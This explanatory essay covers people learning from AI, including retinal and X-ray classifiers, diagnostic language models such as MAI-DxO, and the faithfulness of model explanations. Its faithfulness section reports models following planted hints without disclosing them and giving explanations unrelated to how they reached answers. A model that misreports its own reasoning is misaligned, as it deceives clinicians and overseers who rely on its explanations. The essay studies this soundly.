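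A human partner who still knows something useful can become a burden to an engine. Suppose the engine errs in 1 per cent of positions, and its partner, an excellent judge, objects to 80 per cent of the errors and only 5 per cent of the good moves. In 10,000 moves the partner will object to 80 errors and 495 good moves, so about six objections in seven are mistaken. As the engine improves, errors become rarer and the proportion of mistaken objections grows, so the partner has to become more discriminating just to avoid doing harm.

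In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines, but people still make the final decision. They choose the opening, decide which moves the engine analyzes, and look for positions that engines evaluate incorrectly, such as fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a barrier that the opponent can't break through. In recent world championship finals, more than nine in ten games have been draws.

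This doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so when both sides rarely make losing mistakes, even a brilliant idea may not win. A player could understand a position better than the engine and still only draw.

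## Medical images: signals that doctors do not see

A chess player who doubts an engine's move can play on from it and see what happens, but an image classifier (a network that labels pictures) gives a doctor only a word or a number about one patient. In several well-known cases, the label describes something no doctor can see in the picture.

### Learning from labels

To train a classifier, engineers collect images and label each one with what the network should predict. They hold some images back and stop adjusting the weights once accuracy on these no longer improves. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues followed this procedure with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

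Nobody tells the network which features in an image matter. If doctors produce the labels by reading the images, the network mostly learns to match their judgement. If the labels come from a patient's record or a register of deaths instead, the network can reduce its error by using any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label, whether or not a doctor has ever noticed it.

Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the label than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

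A high AUC can come from features that are almost useless one at a time. Suppose a feature differs between men and women by only a fifth of its standard deviation, the usual measure of how much it varies from person to person. Someone who relied on that feature alone would rank about 56 pairs in 100 correctly, hardly better than guessing. If a network adds up *n* independent features of this strength, then

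AUC = Φ(0.2 × √*n* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. With 25 features the AUC is 0.76, with 100 it is 0.92, and with 200 it is 0.98. Real features partly repeat one another, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a signal of this kind could be very reliable and have no single location or name, and nobody could weigh 200 faint features by eye.

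### Three signals without a description

Eye doctors cannot tell a man's retina from a woman's. Poplin and colleagues trained their networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, some from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. They then tested the networks on other patients from the same two sources. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. In the British group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

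The team also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events over the next five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, against 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. Age alone and blood pressure alone each gave 0.66, so the network may mostly have detected in the eye what doctors already measure in other ways. The test group had at most 150 such events, which leaves a wide margin of error.

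To look for the signals, the team made heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affect the output. Three ophthalmologists noted what each map highlighted without knowing what the network was predicting. For blood pressure, 98 of 100 maps highlighted the blood vessels. For sex, 78 highlighted the optic disc, the pale circle where the nerve leaves the eye, and 71 highlighted the vessels. For body mass index, 99 highlighted nothing in particular. The maps came from separate, smaller and less accurate networks, so they may not show what the best network used. They also didn't show the ophthalmologists how to tell a man's optic disc from a woman's.

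It has been even harder to explain how networks predict a patient's race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. (The 2022 journal version lists Judy Gichoya as first author.) The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.95 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks could also predict race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

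Banerjee and colleagues then tested possible explanations one by one. If a suspected factor carried the signal, it should predict race well by itself, or predictions should become much less accurate without it.

| Suspected source | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
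| Different diseases | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Bone density | Remove the detail in the brightest areas, then train | 0.94 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| One part of the picture | Blank out any one ninth, then train | 0.90 to 0.91 (White patients) |
| One part of the picture | Train on one ninth only | 0.60 to 0.88 (White patients) |

The researchers also filtered out the large structures and kept only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks trained on these pictures still predicted race accurately. When the team removed the fine texture instead, accuracy stayed high until the pictures were obviously blurred. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the predictions.

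These tests are strong evidence against any single cause. As Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, they do not exclude a combination. If the signal were made of many faint features, removing any one of them would change very little. The team also writes that adding noise did not weaken the prediction, but in their own results the AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy test images, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones. Part of that fall may have occurred because the network had trained only on clear images.

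In another experiment, the team took a network trained only to detect disease, kept its weights fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations, much as chess researchers use probes. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. As in chess, this doesn't show that the network uses race when it diagnoses. But if a network did use race and missed disease in Black patients as a result, a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice.

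The third signal is in the electrocardiogram, or ECG, which records the heart's voltage over time from electrodes on the skin. Raghunath, Ulloa Cerna and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Mortality From 12-lead Electrocardiogram Voltage Data*, trained a network on 1.17 million ECGs to predict whether the patient would die within a year. On 168,914 other patients, the AUC was 0.88. Among the 45,285 of these patients whose ECGs a physician had read as normal, the AUC was still 0.85. All the patients belonged to one regional American health system, and the study did not test the network elsewhere. Part of the signal may be age, which other networks can estimate from an ECG.

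Cardiologists could not find the signal either. An earlier version of the study, *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019), describes a blinded survey in which three cardiologists compared pairs of normal-looking ECGs, one from a patient who died within a year and one from a patient who survived. They then studied 240 pairs with the answers marked, and still generally could not see the difference. The cardiologists were like the comparison group in Michie's ultra-strong criterion, who study the data without the machine's explanation. A second group could not be taught the machine's explanation, because there was none to give them.

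### Heat maps and altered images

Neural networks for images usually slide small grids of weights across the picture. Each grid produces an activation map, which shows how strongly one pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM, a common way to make heat maps, uses these activation maps.

1. Run the image through the network and note the score *y* for the predicted label.
2. For each map *A*ₖ in the last layer of maps, calculate how much *y* would rise if the activations in it rose slightly. The average over the whole map is that map's weight, *a*ₖ.
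3. At every place, add up *a*₁*A*₁ + *a*₂*A*₂ + … and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Stretch the result over the original picture and colour it.

The third step adds together maps that each stood for a different pattern, so the heat map can show where the important features are but not what they are. If the optic disc lights up, the network may have responded to its size, its colour, the sharpness of its edge or the vessels that cross it. A doctor who sees the bright patch will probably think of a reason for it, but the doctor may have supplied that reason, as Kasparov may have supplied the "sense of danger".

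Heat maps can also mislead about where the information is. Banerjee and colleagues covered the areas that their heat maps highlighted and ran the X-rays through the network again. The AUC for predicting race stayed above 0.86, which means that much of the information about race was elsewhere in the image.

A counterfactual image goes further. It is an altered version of the picture that the network labels differently, and comparing the two can reveal which visible change made the difference. For an image *x* and a network *f*, a program looks for the image *x*′ with the smallest value of

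error(*f*(*x*′), the opposite label) + *c* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

The first term pushes the prediction to flip, the second keeps the picture close to the original, and *c* sets the balance between them. The program repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the total, until the label flips.

This simple version often fails, because changes too small for a person to see can flip a network's output. Researchers therefore require the new image to look natural, often by generating it with a second network trained on real images. The altered image might then have thicker blood vessels, which a doctor can describe. But the second network may also alter features that the classifier ignores, because they tend to occur with thick vessels in real eyes. A counterfactual image therefore gives researchers an idea that they still need to test in real patients.

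### Turning a network's ability into visible signs

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied how a neural network identifies a person's sex from retinal photographs. They used pictures of the network's behaviour only as a source of guesses, which they then checked on photographs of other people's eyes.

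The researchers used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, about 70 per cent to train a network to predict sex and the rest to tune and test it. They had excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not infer sex from diseases more common in men or women. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.66 for images from a public collection and 0.73 for images from Vancouver General Hospital. This is far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reached with many more patients, but better than chance. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

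The team made heat maps, which again highlighted mainly the disc and the vessels. They also had a program alter real photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Photographs altered toward "male" gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their discs had sharper edges and stood out more from the background. The discs faded in photographs altered toward "female".

The researchers used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences they might find in real eyes. Four concerned the disc and its surroundings, such as men's discs being larger, brighter and sharper at the edge. The other ten concerned the vessels, which a program counted by tracing them as a network of branches and nodes, the points where branches meet or end. Where needed, the team divided lengths and areas by a standard distance in each eye, so that a closer photograph would not make everything seem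 larger.

They measured 100 photographs that had played no part in training, and nine of the 14 differences appeared. With so many guesses, some could have succeeded by luck, so the team measured those nine again in 400 more photographs and applied a stricter statistical test. Five held up. Compared with women's eyes, men's eyes had:

- a greater total length of vessels
- more branches
- more nodes
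- more of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels
- a darker ring around the optic disc

The disc looked more prominent in men in the altered pictures, but none of the predictions about its size, brightness or edge held true in real eyes. If the researchers had relied on the pictures alone, they might have taught doctors to look for a sign that doesn't exist.

The researchers then tried to teach people the signs. Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Both groups scored 52 per cent, no better than chance. Both groups then had about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each. The ophthalmologists scored about 74 per cent during practice.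 In a final test without feedback, they did far better than in the first test (*p* < 0.001). The effect size was 2.63, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. According to the university's Centre for Brain Health, the nonexperts improved too.

Every question paired a man's eye with a woman's, so the percentage correct is directly comparable to an AUC. By this measure, the ophthalmologists did about as well during practice as the network had on the Vancouver images.

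This is one of the clearest cases of people learning to see something that a network could detect but they at first could not. But no group practised on the 50 pairs without hearing about the signs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of practice. The cardiologists' failure after 240 marked pairs suggests that examples alone may not be enough, though that was a different and perhaps much harder task.

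The measurements also show that the five differences between the eyes are real, but not that the network relied on them, so they may not faithfully explain its answers. They probably leave much of the stronger networks' ability unexplained as well. Another group had already combined familiar clinical measurements of the retina, such as the path of the vessels and the shape of the disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives the AUC of that combination as 0.78 in young adults, which would mean 22 mistakes in 100 pairs, against three for the network of Poplin and colleagues. Delavari and colleagues add that the group tested about 40 measurements on one set of images without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences it found may be due to chance.

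### When the signal comes from the hospital

An unexplained signal may come from how the images were collected rather than from the patient's body. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected the disease almost perfectly in chest X-rays. Some of these teams had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from a different one. A network trained on such data can reduce its error just by learning to tell the collections apart.

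DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). The networks they trained in the same way were nearly perfect on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers place there to mark left and right. The team also used a generative network to alter X-rays without COVID-19 so that a classifier would label them as positive, and the changes included these markings.

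The letters were a shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The explanation tools worked well here. Anyone can understand the signal once someone points it out, and a doctor who understands it has good reason to distrust the classifier.

A shortcut of this kind would probably have failed when Banerjee and colleagues tested their networks at other hospitals, so their result is unlikely to depend on one hospital's equipment or labels. But some shortcuts are common across hospitals. If staff at most hospitals X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network could learn to recognise bedside images and still pass a test at a new hospital.

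Researchers can prevent a network from using the shortcuts they think of. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. It used 2,967 images, selected so that the two groups matched in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar. This prevented a network from identifying women by, for example, their milder disease, but matching does not control for differences that nobody recorded.

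### New disease markers from trained networks

Sex is easy to look up in a patient's record, so a visible sign of it has little medical use. Researchers have begun to use the same approach to look for signs of disease. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Exploration of Clinically Significant Diabetic Retinal Neurodegeneration*, Yoshida, Murakami and colleagues used explanation tools to find possible signs of nerve damage in retinal scans from 397 people with diabetic eye disease. Specialists then judged these signs in 244 of the patients' other eyes. This is a weaker test than using new patients, because a person's two eyes share the same age, genes and history of diabetes.

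Other programs learn what a healthy retina looks like, without any disease labels, and mark whatever doesn't fit. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, a review by Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, found that such programs can recover signs that doctors already know. They work best for signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, and still have difficulty with faint abnormalities, which people are also most likely to have missed.

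A more direct approach is to look inside the network. In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, published an example that used blood samples instead of images. Its *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a network from the company Prima Mente that processes fragments of DNA floating in the blood. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build a classifier that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported an 89 per cent success rate for detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

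Researchers already knew that Alzheimer's affects methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA, and Goodfire expected the network to rely on it. Probes could read both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment from the activations. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the team used another network to split the activations into simpler features, then calculated how much each feature affected the output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

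A biological link is plausible. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein, with about 147 base pairs (the units of DNA) on each spool. When cells die, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between the spools, so the fragment lengths partly reflect how the DNA was packed.

The team then built a much simpler model that people can read. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of DNA. From these 2,478 candidates, they kept 11 that stayed useful when they repeatedly resampled the training data. The model multiplies each of the 11 by a weight and adds the results.

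They trained it on a group of 81 people at Oxford and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

| Simple model | AUC on the 25 people | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three together | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over to new patients better than the markers in earlier research, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this. If about half of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08. The model did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that it isn't just detecting brain disease in general.

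Goodfire's explanation is closer to a faithful account of its network than the five signs in the retina are of theirs, because it comes from tracing what affected the network's output. But fragment length may still not be a sign of Alzheimer's, since the network may be picking up a difference in how the samples were collected, as Goodfire notes. For example, if a tube of blood stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. The team tried to reduce such effects by ranking the regions within each person instead of comparing raw lengths, but this works only if poor handling affects all the regions in the same way.

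## Diagnosis by language models: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis may not be the ones that produced it. The model reads a patient's history and test results, names a disease and explains its choice in the language doctors use with each other. A doctor can read that explanation in a minute, whereas Goodfire had to examine the inside of a network to find out that it was responding to the length of DNA fragments.

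### How accurate the models are

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases with their final diagnoses, and researchers have tested diagnostic programs on them since the 1950s. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3 per cent of cases, and its first choice was correct in 52 per cent.

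Some of the answers might have been in the model's training data. It succeeded in 79.8 per cent of the cases published before that data ended and 73.5 per cent (25 of 34) of the later ones. Thirty-four cases are too few to rule out that memorised answers helped.

The team also compared o1, the finished version of the model, with two senior doctors on 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. All three worked from the written record available at each of three stages. Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from o1. The table shows how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

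| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

By the time of hospital admission, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients. Neither o1 nor the doctors could see or question the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. The 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the published version dropped "superhuman" from the title.

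Doctors usually have to gather the facts before they can interpret them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this, built from 304 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then gives one final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the information requested. If the doctor or program orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would suggest that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct.

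Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three likeliest diagnoses with a probability for each, and updates them after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
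- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

In the 2025 preprint, the most accurate version of MAI-DxO solved 85.5 per cent of the cases, and 21 doctors averaged 19.9 per cent on the newest 56. All the doctors were generalists, although many of these cases would normally go to a specialist. The doctors also couldn't use search engines, other online sources or language models.

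*Science* published a revised study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in October 2026. The doctors could now use textbooks and the internet, according to Lapid in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that they scored 36.1 per cent and MAI-DxO 83.2 per cent. On 325 emergency cases, the doctors scored 46.8 per cent and the system 80.3 per cent. The answers to those emergency cases may be unreliable, as Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 cases from the collection and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13.

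A third study seems to contradict the first two. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 textbook cases in stages. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once it had all the information, but failed more than 80 per cent of the time at the differential diagnosis, the early list of diseases that could explain the symptoms.

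Most of this conflict comes from how the answers were marked. Brodeur and colleagues gave full credit to any list that contained the right disease, whatever else was on it. Rao and colleagues asked models to select every option that applied, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* explains that anything less than a fully correct answer counted as a failure. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only about 20 per cent of the time (0.82^8).

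The overall scores also suggest that the models got many of the parts right. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five categories as a pentagon and divided its area by that of a reference pentagon to get the score. If the reference stands for perfect answers, a model that is equally accurate in every category scores the square of its accuracy, so the best score, 0.78, would mean about 88 per cent accuracy. Still, the weakness at the start of a case is probably real, since the models tended to settle on a single answer too early. Rao and colleagues compared the models with an answer key, not with doctors, so it's hard to tell how doctors would have scored under the same marking.

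None of these studies tested the newest models. The smartmania.cz article *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* reports that the published version of MAI-DxO ran on GPT-5 and that the study left out GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that Microsoft says the results held with GPT-5.5.

### One case, step by step

Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who drank hand sanitizer and became intoxicated. OpenAI's model o3, working without the five roles, focused on the side effects of an antibiotic. It ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis that cost $3,431. With the five roles, the system raised the possibility of poisoning inside the hospital in its first round, because of the timing. It asked about hand sanitizer before ordering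 any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test showed raised acetone, and the system reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

The table follows the ranking through the case. The percentages are invented, to show how the updating works.

| Finding | Antibiotic side effect | Withdrawal | Hand sanitizer | What a doctor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New symptoms in hospital | 50% | 40% | 10% | Whether the symptoms began after the antibiotic, and whether the list omits anything dangerous |
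| Patient admits drinking sanitizer | 6% | 4% | 90% | Whether a bottle is missing, and whether the patient repeats the account |
| Raised acetone | under 1% | 1% | 99% | Whether the blood also contains the alcohol used in the sanitizer |

Updating the ranking means multiplying each probability by the chance of seeing the new finding if that diagnosis were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to 100 per cent. If 80 per cent of patients who had drunk sanitizer would admit it, and 1 per cent of the others would wrongly say they had, hand sanitizer gets 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the other two diagnoses together get 90 × 0.01 = 0.9. Hand sanitizer's share is then 8 ÷ 8.9, or about 90 per cent.

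The last row depends on the liver turning isopropyl alcohol, an ingredient in many hand sanitizers, into acetone. But heavy drinking and lack of food can also raise acetone, so a careful doctor would look for isopropyl alcohol itself.

A doctor can follow and check all of this, but it doesn't explain why the model suggested hand sanitizer. The model may have inferred it from the timing, as it wrote. Or, if the published case was in its training data, it may have reproduced the answer from there and added the timing as a justification. MAI-DxO did about as well on the newest 56 cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended, so memory cannot explain most of its success, though it could still explain this diagnosis.

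The readable procedure also accounts for little of the system's accuracy. On its own, o3 solved 78.6 per cent of the cases. Adding the five roles raised this to 81.9 per cent and cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. So a doctor who understands how the panel works still doesn't know how the model reached the right diagnosis in most of these cases.

### How to test a stated reason

Language models write very good explanations. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians mark 80 of o1-preview's answers to teaching cases on a ten-point scale for documenting clinical reasoning, and 78 got full marks. Senior doctors had got full marks on 28 of 80 answers, and doctors in training on 16 of 72. The scale measures whether a person can read and follow the written reasoning, so a model could get full marks even if the reasons it wrote had no influence on its answer.

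To find out whether the reasons are also faithful, and really produced the answer, researchers can change the case:

1. Give the model a case and record its diagnosis and its reasons.
2. Change or plant one factor, such as a note that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run both versions several times, because a model can answer the same case differently on different runs. If the diagnoses shift by more than this normal variation, the factor influenced them.
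4. See whether the reasons mention the factor.

The result is a disclosure rate:

*disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasons mention the factor ÷ all answers the factor changed*

If a planted note changes 40 diagnoses and the model mentions the note in 10 of them, the rate is 25 per cent.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and checked whether models mentioned the hints in their explanations. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.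 These models are now well over a year old, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such hints are too easy to use, because a model can adopt the professor's answer without working anything out. When METR tried hints that were useful only after several steps of calculation, the models nearly always wrote the steps down. By the same logic, a diagnosis that depends on a long chain of inferences should leave traces in the model's reasoning, unless training has made that reasoning harder to read. The model may leave no such traces when it recognises a diagnosis at once.

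Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the activations inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant woman with pain under the right ribs, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision, which is a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, but the team found activity in the network that corresponded to it. When they suppressed that activity, the model instead suggested a symptom that fitted gallbladder disease. If the model had given pre-eclampsia as its reason, the explanation would have been faithful on that point.

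The same study found a case in which the model's explanation did not match how it had reached its answer. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is the explanation people usually write.

### Results from medicine

Researchers have done fewer such tests on medical questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a study of three commercial models, planted hints in the questions and found that the models readily followed them without saying so. It also found that the models' written steps often had no effect on the answer. The order of the answer options, which had misled older models in other tests, made little difference.

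Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis from the findings should see that the diagnosis isn't listed and choose the new option. Accuracy fell for all six models, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3. This suggests that some models had relied on recognising a familiar answer, even where they could have explained it well. But a model may also avoid the new option because it is awkward, so the full drop can't be taken as a measure of faked reasoning.

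Unlike a planted hint, a patient's income or sexuality may appear in any medical record. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They also recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

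The study applied the first half of the faithfulness test by showing that the descriptions changed the answers, but it didn't measure how often the models' reasons mentioned those descriptions. Suppose a model recommends a scan for a rich patient but not for a poor one with the same symptoms, and its explanation mentions only the symptoms both times. A doctor who sees only one of these patients could agree with the whole explanation and have no way of knowing that income had mattered, though comparing the two answers would show it.

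All these tests cover only the factors that somebody thought to change. A model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out something else that influenced its answer, and if a model rarely mentions the hints, that doesn't mean the rest of its explanation is false.

### Doctors' own explanations

Doctors may also be wrong about why they reached a diagnosis. Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies medical decisions, writes in an article on NDTV that experienced doctors have "illness scripts", mental pictures of how each disease usually looks. When a case is familiar, they match it to a script "almost without thinking". Parsons doesn't say that doctors make up their reasons, but a doctor who recognises pneumonia at a glance may have to work out afterwards which details led to the diagnosis.

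In some experiments, people are bad at identifying the reasons for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) reports a similar finding in medicine. Family doctors decided whether to prescribe cholesterol drugs for a long series of imaginary patients. The factors that predicted a doctor's decisions often differed from the ones the doctor claimed to use.

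Doctors have faced a test much like the one Omar and colleagues gave to language models. In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman and colleagues (1999) showed 720 doctors recorded interviews in which actors played patients with chest pain, using scripts that differed only in the patients' details. The doctors recommended catheterization, a detailed heart examination, for 79 per cent of the Black women and 91 per cent of the other patients. Probably few of them would have given the patient's race and sex as the reason.

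It would therefore be unfair to expect a model's explanation to include everything that influenced its answer, because no doctor could meet that standard. But a plausible explanation is better evidence of the real reasons when it comes from a doctor. Other doctors have similar minds and training, so they have some idea of what might have swayed a colleague, such as tiredness or a recent case that went badly. A language model has learned from human writing which reasons usually accompany a diagnosis, and it can give those reasons even when its calculation worked quite differently, as in the addition problem.

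A model's hidden bias can also affect more patients than one doctor's bias, because thousands of hospitals may use the same model and repeat the same error, each time with a reasonable explanation.

In one respect, language models are easier to investigate than doctors. Each doctor in Schulman's study saw only one recording, so the researchers could detect a bias in the group but could not say which doctors had it. A doctor shown the same case again with a different race would remember the first patient. A hospital can repeat a case with a language model as often as it likes, with no memory carried over, and can test the exact version it plans to use.

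## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a machine's errors

A hospital that tests a model before installing it will miss some errors, which doctors then have to catch one patient at a time. Regulators hope explanations will help. Many studies measure whether doctors trust a machine more when it explains itself, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists do. But more trust is useful only when the machine is right. A better test is whether doctors who see an explanation both accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often than doctors who see only the prediction.

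Their overall accuracy depends on both:

*accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × R*

An explanation that only makes the machine's advice more persuasive raises doctors' accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong. If the machine is usually right, overall accuracy still goes up, even though the doctors have become worse at catching errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so a doctor who agreed with everything would have got every case right.

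### A model with a deliberate bias

In a 2023 trial published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues deliberately gave some wrong advice to 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases unaided and six with a model's scores, which the researchers had biased in three of the six.

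The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that another model overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

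| Help from the model | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction alone | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have helped somewhat. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm.

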